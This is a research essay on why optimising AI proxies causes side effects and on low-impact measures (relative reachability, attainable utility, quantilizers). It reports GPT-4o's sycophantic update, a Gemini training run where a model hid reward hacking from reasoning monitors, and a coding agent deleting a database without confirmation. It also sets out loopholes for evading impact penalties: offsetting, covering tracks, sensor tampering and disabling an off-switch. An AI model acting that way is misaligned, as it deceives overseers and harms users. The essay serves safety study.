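For the recommender, the sensitivity of attribute $i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. It starts at 1/2 for ad revenue and quality and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was initially the right one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, a small enough improvement in it also improves true utility. At $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ all four sensitivities are 1/10, and the designers should stop or choose a new proxy.

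This result requires the machine to waste nothing. Otherwise it might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately. People must also be able to update the proxy before the world has changed much, which limits how fast the machine may act.

Another remedy is to prevent the machine from changing the attributes that the proxy omits, and impact penalties try to approximate this. If the proxy has the right weights, any gain in it is then a real gain. But starting from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, the machine could make no gain, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of the budget.

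The two remedies work best together. In each round, the designers choose the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, have the machine maximise their sum, and hold the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best feasible state. The recommender gets there in two rounds:

$$(1, 1, 7, 7) \to (5, 1, 5, 7) \to (5, 5, 5, 5)$$

Ad revenue and diversity both reach 5 in the first round, and quality and well-being both reach 5 in the second. True utility rises from 16 to 18 after the first round and to 20 after the second.

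Neth objects that this assumes away the original difficulty. In the second round, the machine has to track community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was so hard to measure. The designers would also need to know the sensitivity of every attribute, and if they knew that much, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth is right about guarantees, but the main idea still holds. An owner who has only a rough sense that customers are growing tired of emails can still add unsubscribes to the targets.

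The remaining option is to optimise less. In the recommender example, true utility returns to 16 when the system reaches 99% of the highest possible proxy score, and the best point to stop is 71%. Neth suggests that people run a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, stop, and then look for a better one. This only requires them to judge whether things are improving or getting worse, without measuring everything that matters. Even that can be hard to judge, because harm may arrive late, like the candle shop's slow month after the sale, or have other causes.

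Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation from the start, such as the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of always taking the best. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the offers a human shopkeeper might write would be a disaster, and that the agent picks at random from the top 1% of such offers. Even if every disastrous offer is in that top 1%, the chance of picking one is at most

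$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/100} = \frac{1}{100}.$$

An agent that always took the highest-scoring offer might pick a disaster every time. The quantilizer usually avoids the disaster, but it usually passes over the best offer too. It also protects less well when it makes many choices, since a 1% risk per email is too high for a shop that sends one every day.

### When watching becomes pressure

These results all concern a machine that works to raise the proxy. If people only watch a list, the list doesn't affect what the machine does. For example, if the owner keeps a private count of complaints and never acts on it, the agent has no reason to hide the complaint link, and the count remains as good a measure as before.

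Pressure begins when something responds to the numbers. The most direct case is training, in which a developer adjusts the model to score better. Selection has a similar effect, even if no version of the system is trying to improve its score. Suppose the owner tries 20 sets of instructions for the agent and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. Those instructions may have led the agent to write the friendliest emails, or they may have happened to make it put the link where few people would find it. The agent's own planning can also create pressure if the agent can see the complaint count and has worked out that the owner will switch it off at three per thousand.

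Oversight usually creates some selection pressure, because people act on what they measure. Stopping an agent once after an alarm creates very little. But a developer who retrains a model after each alarm until the alarms stop is using the monitor as a training target, perhaps unintentionally. It therefore makes sense to keep some measurements out of training and version selection, and to use them only as a check.

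### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

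OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals are scores that training pushes the model to increase, and OpenAI uses several. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, so this new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

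OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests the company used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, even though it had already written that its models should avoid it. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

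OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it partly repeated the signal OpenAI had just trained the model to increase. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

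The case fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model quite well, since giving more weight to a measured attribute worsened an unmeasured one. However, OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not an experiment that isolated the cause. The company's response was close to their remedy of updating the proxy, as it added tests for sycophancy to the release process. It also promised to let testers' judgement block a release even when the metrics are good, which could help with attributes that nobody has thought to measure.

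### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

In the GPT-4o case, the harm was to something the tests left out. Pressure can also make the measurement itself unreliable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of problems such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did with the faulty test.

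Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features typical of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

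Anyone who monitored the run by counting those terms would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. A reader of the reasoning would have found some mention of the hack in about eight out of nine cases at the start, but in fewer than two out of three by the end.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is fairly good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the silence, although it comes from one small run and one comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they find in the solution. If they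 leave the reasoning alone, it is more likely to remain a useful place to look for the shortcuts they missed.

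## Describing the world by a very large set of variables

If an AI system sacrifices whatever its targets omit, people could tell it to leave everything else alone. The candle shop's owner would ask the agent to raise sales while changing as little else as possible. The owner wouldn't have to mention the rival's wax or the customers' patience, since "everything else" includes both.

But every action changes everything else, at least slightly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Safe impact measure* that the gravity of a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly $4 \times 10^{-31}$ metres per second squared. An agent that tries to affect as few particles as possible has no reason to prefer sending one email to sending 4,000, because either choice affects every particle. Adding up how far the particles move doesn't help either. Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny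 differences grow into large ones, so any sneeze eventually rearranges the atmosphere about as thoroughly as a deliberately caused storm would. If every action gets the same enormous impact score, subtracting that score as a penalty doesn't change how the actions rank, so the agent acts as it would have without the penalty.

Yudkowsky therefore requires a safe measure of impact to capture every change that people might care about, without raising so many alarms that no plan counts as low-impact.

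### The frame problem

In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty while working out how to describe actions in mathematical logic. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red block blue and then moves it into the garden. The program can't infer that the block is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The programmer can add a statement for each property that each action does *not* change, but with $M$ actions and $N$ properties this takes almost $M \times N$ statements. For ten kinds of action and a million properties, that is nearly ten million.

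This is the frame problem in its original form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved it with logics that assume a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it changed. Philosophers took up the broader question of how a reasoner can know which effects it may ignore.

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the question with a series of robots. Each robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans before it acts. R1D1 has just deduced that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting another proof, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, can label effects as irrelevant, but it is still outside the room labelling thousands of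 them when its bomb explodes.

Lormand's *Frame Problem* attributes to the philosopher John Haugeland the version of the problem closest to monitoring, which is how to keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them. Which variables are relevant depends on the task, so a fixed list is a poor answer. After taking a cup from a cupboard, a robot that makes tea needs to know that the cup can now be filled, while a robot that cleans needs to know that part of the shelf is now clear.

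Even counting changes requires a choice of variables. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. Nobody would include fridgeons in an impact measure, because people don't care about them. An agent that only counts changed variables has no such reason to leave them out.

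### Twenty billion questions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed using an enormous number of variables to avoid having to decide which ones are relevant. Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) suggests the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, the ticket prices of travelling circuses and the pesticides used on strawberries. Most of these have little to do with safety, but the hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing at least some of them.

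Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned the idea into a formula. The AI chooses the plan with the highest value of

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on $u$ so that the AI can't justify a huge impact by an even larger gain. The shop agent, for example, might get $u = 1$ for raising sales by 10% and nothing extra for going further.

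The baseline is a world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To define it, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the AI's start signal must pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ mean that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ that it doesn't. The AI compares its predictions for the two cases.

It can't compare exact worlds, since a world that contains the running AI has no chance of occurring after $\neg X$. This is why the proposal needs *coarse-graining*, which treats many detailed worlds as one because they agree on the chosen variables. Let $V_w$ be the list of values that the variables take in world $w$. All worlds with the same list form one cell, and the penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

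$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

If one cell has a probability of 3% with the AI on and 1% with it off, and no other cell differs by more, then $R = 0.02$. Two variables sorted into ten bands each give 100 cells, and 20 such variables give $10^{20}$. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or even billions of diverse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io. The variables can include the whole county's electricity use, if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise, but not the AI's own use, which would reveal at once whether the AI was on.

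These variables only define the cells, so nobody has to measure them. The AI estimates the probabilities itself. A human overseer therefore avoids the many false alarms that a billion indicators would produce, but has to rely on the AI to estimate its own impact. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise this weakness, and worry that an AI might modify the part of itself that calculates probabilities.

The definitions don't have to be exact either. For instance, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing. The comparison only requires that the definition sort worlds into cells in the same way whether or not the AI was on, and it would still do so.

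### How much the penalty should count

Suppose the shop agent is considering a modest plan to write a better newsletter and a sweeping plan to take control of every candle seller in the region.

| Plan | $u$ | $R$ | $U$ if $\mu = 1$ | $U$ if $\mu = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.798 |
| Sweeping plan | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

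With $\mu = 1$ the agent writes the newsletter, and with $\mu = 0.1$ it takes over the region's candle trade. The newsletter plan scores highest for any $\mu$ between about 0.42 and 40. That range is wide, but an owner who doesn't know the agent's estimates can't work out where it begins or ends.

The obvious procedure is to start with a $\mu$ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might lead to a dangerous plan. There may be no setting that is both safe and useful. If the newsletter had $R = 0.4$ instead of 0.02, the agent would do nothing for any $\mu$ above 2 and choose the sweeping plan for any $\mu$ below 2.

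Such a high penalty for useful work is plausible. News of an AI's achievement might affect economic policy or the later development of AI, and an AI that foresaw this would have to count those effects as part of its impact. This is a bigger problem for the first low-impact AI than for the thousandth, whose achievements would attract little attention.

### Testing the formula with coin flips

The formula for $R$ also has a serious flaw, which appears when the variables are hard to predict. Suppose there are 20 independent variables, each equally likely to come out as 0 or 1, like coin flips. They form $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, equally likely cells. If the AI fixes one variable at 1, half of the cells become impossible and the other half become twice as likely. Every cell has then moved by

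$$R = \frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.00000095,$$

or about one in a million, even though the AI has complete control of something it should have left alone. If it fixes ten of the 20 variables, $R$ is still only about 0.001.

Adding variables makes this worse, because it spreads the same probability over more cells. Armstrong and Levinstein expected the opposite, that each new variable would make it harder for the AI to find a plan with a large impact and a small penalty. Their expectation would be reasonable if the AI could predict nearly all the variables, since a single cell would then hold most of the probability and any disturbance would show. Nobody can predict a billion varied facts about the world that well. So even if the list included the rival's wax stock, the shop agent could double that stock with almost no penalty.

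Armstrong's 2012 version adds up the differences over all cells instead of taking the largest. Half of this sum is the *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c} |P(c \mid X) - P(c \mid \neg X)|$$

It runs from 0, when the AI makes no difference, to 1, when every cell that is possible with the AI is impossible without it. Fixing one of the 20 coin flips gives 0.5, which is more sensible.

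This measure has the opposite fault. Suppose the AI shifts each of $n$ independent variables from a probability of 0.50 to $0.50 + \delta$. For large $n$ and small $\delta$, the distance is approximately

$$\text{TV} \approx 2\,\Phi(\delta \sqrt{n}) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. A shift from 0.50 to 0.52 gives 0.02 for one variable, about 0.47 for 1,000 and 0.95 for 10,000. With a million variables, a shift to just 0.501 already gives about 0.68.

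| What the AI does | Largest change in any cell | Total variation distance | Largest change in any one variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes 1 of 20 variables | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixes 10 of 20 variables | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Shifts 1,000 variables from 0.50 to 0.52 | Almost 0 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Shifts 10,000 variables from 0.50 to 0.52 | Almost 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

A small shift in 10,000 variables might be a serious diffuse effect or the ordinary result of a shop sending a newsletter, and the total variation distance is 0.95 in both cases. Anything else the agent then does can add at most another $0.05\mu$ to the penalty, which is the same problem that counting particles had.

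Real variables are not independent, so 10,000 of them may behave more like a few hundred, but the problem returns as the list grows. The last column of the table is a simple compromise that avoids both faults. However, a measure that takes the variables one at a time misses changes in how they relate to each other. An AI could make two coin flips always agree without changing the odds of either, and the measure would miss a price-fixing arrangement between two shops for the same reason. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their maximum could work, but they don't specify one.

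### An AI that leaves no trace

Another of their proposals needs no list of variables. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London but nobody today could tell whether they ever existed, they probably had very little impact. Likewise, an AI would have a low impact if nobody could later tell whether it had been turned on.

Armstrong and Levinstein make this a matter of degree by imagining an ideal reasoner who looks at the world some time later, perhaps after 50 years. The reasoner receives a random fraction $\rho$ of all the facts about the world at that time, and $\rho$ grows until those facts are ten times as likely if the AI was turned on as if it was not, or the reverse. A tiny fraction of the facts would reveal an AI that had covered the Earth in factories, but the reasoner might need nearly all of them to detect one that had filtered some spam.

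A high $\rho$ therefore means a low impact, so the penalty has to fall as $\rho$ rises. The formula in the paper uses $\rho$ itself as the penalty, which would reward an AI for being conspicuous. Using $1 - \rho$ instead corrects this. A more basic concern is that the corrected penalty rewards an AI for covering its tracks, when an overseer needs it to leave a clear record. Even if the ideal reasoner noticed a deleted log, the shop's owner might not.

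Armstrong also considered comparing how much the AI's existence reveals about the future with how much other facts reveal. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong judged this information-based approach the most promising of the 2012 ideas. Someone must still decide how to weigh one fact against another, and Armstrong admitted in the 2012 post that he had no clear way to do this.

### Sneezes and hurricanes

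In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with such a penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back to its baseline. His example was an AI that only answers questions about computer programs. It answers "yes", seeing the answer makes the user sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out, and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

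Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that the AI has no idea what a sneeze will do to the weather. In Christiano's simplified model, a hurricane depends on a million small events, and changing any one of them reverses the outcome. Suppose that the AI is 99% sure about each of 1,000 of these events. The probability of a hurricane, as far as the AI can tell, then differs from 50% by at most

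$$\frac{1}{2} \times 0.98^{1000} \approx 0.0000000008.$$

A sneeze reverses the direction of this difference, so it changes the probability by less than two in a billion, and the AI has nothing to cancel out. The AI must estimate each cell's probability with and without itself, and only then subtract. If it instead estimated the difference between the two actual futures, it would count the hurricane as a large effect even without knowing where one would strike.

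Another participant, writing as wedrifid, then replaced the hurricane with a chain of events that a very intelligent AI could predict. The answer amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to a discovery in physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might be worse, since it would reveal that the question was important. Yudkowsky welcomed the example.

Christiano answered with a stricter design, in which the penalty covers only the world outside a sealed box during the next hour. After 30 minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except the answer, and after an hour they read it. Yudkowsky asked whether this differed from giving the AI goals that end after an hour, limiting the length of its answer, and blowing up the computer. Christiano described the design as a formal version of "stay in the box" and doubted that a more useful kind of low impact was possible.

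Christiano was right about chaos, because effects that nobody can predict don't force an AI to do anything drastic. But wedrifid's chain is a problem for an agent like the one in the candle shop, whose work has predictable effects that last for months.

Ignoring unpredictable effects can also hide harm. If an AI releases a poison that will kill 100 people in a city of a million, and it doesn't know which 100, each resident's chance of survival falls by only 0.01 percentage points. A variable for the city's total deaths would reveal the harm more clearly than separate variables for each resident, provided someone had thought to include it.

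### Cancelling effects and freezing the world

An AI can keep a variable at its baseline by leaving it alone, or by changing it and then changing it back, which researchers call *offsetting*. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cures cancer and then kills other people to hold the death rate steady. In the shop, if the list includes the region's total candle sales, the agent can sell more without a penalty by making the rival sell less.

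The owner would allow too much by exempting every consequence of success at the task from the measure. Suppose people tell an AI to paint all cars pink, and it uses a paint made of self-replicating machines. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the paint will spread to everything else. Both are consequences of painting the cars. To exempt only the first, someone has to judge which consequences are acceptable, and the measure was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

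Armstrong and Levinstein have a partial answer. Suppose an AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and a year later its owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. If the AI is off, a stock picked at random has a one in 1,000 chance of the same success. The AI measures its impact only against the worlds where the random pick succeeds, so the success itself does not count as impact. In the candle shop, the agent would compare itself with worlds in which sales rose by 10% without it, and would have much less reason to hold the region's total steady. The method works only if people could have succeeded by luck, so it suits a rise in candle sales better than a cure for cancer.

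An instruction to change little could also lead an AI to try to control other people and events so that they stay on the baseline. For example, it might manipulate its programmers into doing exactly what they would have done without it, or take control of the weather so that its later actions can't disturb weather patterns.

Christiano and Armstrong reply that the AI can always do nothing. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. The designers only have to ensure that a weather-control system reliably incurs a penalty above 1. With either formula for $R$, no penalty can exceed $\mu$, so $\mu$ has to be greater than 1. The variables also have to register the system while the AI is still building it.

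Doing nothing also has to count as having little impact, and it often doesn't. If the shop agent stops halfway through a promotion, 2,000 customers have an offer that the other 2,000 never received. Stopping preserves this difference from the baseline, a world in which nobody ever turned the agent on, while further intervention might reduce it. The baseline can also be odd, since an owner whose agent failed to start would probably try again.

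### Loopholes in a billion variables

In the 2012 discussion, Armstrong was confident of finding a loophole in any wish for immortality, but wrote that against a few million varied constraints, "I wouldn't know where to begin". Another participant replied by citing the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. The participant guessed that a much more intelligent adversary would have a 1% chance of beating such a system on each attempt, and that each attempt would take a few days. At three days per attempt, the adversary would have about a 70% chance of succeeding within a year. The 1% is only a guess, but the calculation suggests that it is risky to trust a system because its loopholes look hard for people to find.

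One loophole is that an AI could seize control first and restore the variables afterwards. Armstrong proposes penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that the AI can't make up for the seizure later. An AI could also tamper with what the variables refer to, for example by keeping a sensor's reading of atmospheric iron constant while the iron itself increased. Several participants thought that making an AI care about the iron and not the reading was one of the hardest parts of AI safety. Armstrong thought it would still be much easier than defining human values.

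Yudkowsky proposes a stricter standard, the Omni Test. A measure passes if it would flag any plan with a large influence on the future, even if the AI gained perfect control over every particle in the universe. A list of variables fails this test because such an AI could hold everything on the list at its baseline and change the rest. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values, and they intend the list to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful. Two later measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, compare which options remain open instead of using a list.

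A measure with loopholes might still help people decide what to check. The AI would list its plan's largest expected effects in order of size, and people would approve or reject each one. Yudkowsky doubts that they could keep up. If ten checkers can each do 4 detailed and 40 quick checks per day, they can look at 440 effects a day, and would not reach a catastrophe ranked 1,000th. A better ranking would help, but it would have to account for how bad an effect is as well as how large.

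### Many systems with a small impact each

Finally, several AI systems can each have a low impact and still change a great deal together. Suppose two shops use the same kind of agent, and each agent will buy the region's last beeswax if the other doesn't. Each correctly predicts that the wax will be gone whatever it does, so it counts its own purchase as having almost no effect, even though the wax would still be there if neither agent had been on.

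Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. Each AI would then calculate its impact as if it were the only one, and would count the whole purchase toward that impact. They call this a patch for one issue, and want a proof that no other issues remain.

An example in their paper gives a reason to doubt that the patch is enough. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each acts as if the other were switched off. Each can then expect the laser to miss and count its own impact as low, but together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get a large benefit from low-impact systems, but two AIs that ignored each other could do large-scale harm in the same way.

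The patch also doesn't address effects that add up across agents. If each of 10,000 shop agents raises the national price of candles by 0.001%, candles cost 10% more, but each agent's impact is tiny even when it calculates that impact as if it were alone.

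## Measuring lost options instead of changed variables

Suppose the candle shop's agent lowers the price of 200 candles by a dollar and then deletes the shop's only copy of its customer list. The first action changes 200 numbers and the second removes only one file, but the owner can restore the prices in a few minutes and can never restore the list. Without it, the shop can't send next month's newsletter or do anything else that needs those 4,000 addresses. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that in 2026 a coding agent running on Claude carried out a destructive database operation at a company called PocketOS without asking anyone to confirm it, and that the backups stored in the same place were lost too.

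In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers proposed measuring an action by what the agent can no longer do afterwards, instead of by which variables the action changed.

### Relative reachability

Suppose the shop also has a robot in its storeroom, whose floor is a three-by-three grid of squares with walls all round. A heavy crate of wax stands on the middle square. The robot can push the crate but can't pull it, so it has to stand behind the crate to move it. Once the crate is against a wall, the robot can't get between them and can only slide the crate along that wall. Once the crate is in a corner, the robot can't move it again. The robot earns a reward of 1 for clearing the middle square, or 1.1 if the crate ends up in a corner, where it takes up less room.

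Planning researchers traditionally call an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the earlier state, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts. This yes-or-no test doesn't help here, because the robot can't return the crate to the middle from a wall or from a corner. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure of degree. They first define how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

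$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The average over chance events is written $\mathbb{E}$. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1, and a lower value makes distant states count for less. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and nothing is random, $R$ is 1 for states the agent can reach and 0 for the rest.

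Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\ R(b;y) - R(x;y)\}$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state, and $y$ runs through all $n$ possible states. The maximum with 0 means that only losses count. The agent maximises its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty.

In the storeroom, the robot can always walk to every free square, so only the crate's position matters, which gives nine states. The crate can reach all nine from the middle, three from the square halfway along a wall, and only one from a corner. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and the middle as the baseline, the penalty is 6/9, or 0.67, for the wall and 8/9, or 0.89, for the corner. If the designers apply the penalty once, at the end, the robot leaves the crate by the wall for any $\beta$ between 0.45 and 1.5. With a lower $\beta$ it chooses the corner, and with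 a higher $\beta$ it does nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which an agent had to push a box out of its way. Agents with no penalty, or with one based on the yes-or-no test, took the shortest path and wedged the box in a corner. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer path and avoided the corner.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$ besides its real task $R$. For each auxiliary goal, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best for that goal alone. The agent compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, and maximises

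$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The denominator expresses the change as a share of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing.

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals: the crate in the middle, the crate halfway along the east wall, and the crate in the north-east corner. Let $Q$ be 1 for a goal the robot can still achieve and 0 otherwise. Pushing the crate to the east wall loses one of the three goals, for a penalty of $\lambda/3$. Pushing it on into the corner loses one of the remaining two, for a further penalty of $\lambda/2$. The robot therefore stops at the wall for any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 3.

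Unlike relative reachability, this formula also penalises gains. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, disabling the switch makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty for losses alone would not count this gain.

### Turner's case against measuring the state of the world

Turner argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) that researchers had started from the wrong question. They asked which things have an impact, then replaced that with the easier question of how much two states of the world differ. Turner thinks they should ask why an event feels like a big deal to someone. Turner's answer is that the event changes how well that person can get what they want.

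Turner once linked impact to changes in the identity of objects, but later listed counterexamples. Losing one's keys, being locked in a room and failing a crucial exam all matter a great deal but leave nearly every object as it was. Turner grants that something physical has to differ for an event to matter, but says most physical differences don't matter to anyone.

In a comment, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that what people want depends on their picture of the world, which may be wrong. Some people, for example, want ghosts to be happy. An AI can preserve what these people expect to be able to get by deceiving them. If it preserves what they can really get, it's unclear what that would mean for ghosts. Turner agreed and added that an AI might distract people who were about to notice that they were driving off a cliff, because noticing would lower their expectations.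 He conceded that the formulas were not good enough to use as an explicit objective.

Another problem is that this explanation is about what people can achieve, while the penalty measures what the agent can achieve. When the rival candle maker orders too much wax, the shop agent's own prospects hardly change. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a related loophole, which they credit to Armstrong. An agent that isn't allowed to become more powerful can build a second system, or persuade a person, to do what it can't do itself.

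### Choosing a baseline

Both measures also need a baseline. Researchers have tried three main ones, and each leads to bad behaviour in some simple case.

| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Case in which it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | A world in which the agent never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break |
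| Stepwise inaction | A world in which the agent skipped only its latest action | The agent opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the sushi and vase cases in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and at first favoured the stepwise baseline. Krakovna later explained on the podcast AXRP why she had changed her mind. Once the agent has opened the door, an open door is the new default, so the agent would be penalised for closing it. "Doing nothing" can also be a terrible default. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, and compared with a crash, an agent that spills coffee on the seats has changed little.

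The inaction baseline allows the agent to close the door, but it becomes less relevant over time. After a year, the candle shop's agent would have to compare the result of every action with a shop that had run for a year without the agent. Krakovna finds all the current options unsatisfying and thinks there may be no good answer.

Turner and colleagues tested such choices in five gridworlds, four of which came from other researchers' earlier work. Depending on the gridworld, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch or stopping a moving pallet. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back.

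| Agent | Tests passed out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Turner and colleagues' full method | 5 |
| Same method, penalising only losses | 4 |
| Same method, inaction baseline | 4 |
| Same method, starting-state baseline | 3 |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | 3 |
| No penalty | 2 |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains. The table is therefore evidence for those two choices, not for measuring goals instead of states. The agent that passed all five tests planned ahead with a perfect model of its world, while a version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch. In the earlier experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of both success and safety, but an owner who had such a measure would not need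 the penalty.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be chosen at random. Turner and colleagues drew 30 for each trial, and in one test as few as five were enough. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

Those gridworlds had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward doesn't depend on green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them.

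Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in worlds of this kind with billions of states, using a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress its observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high, and nobody chose what the number represented. They then compared the agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

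| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

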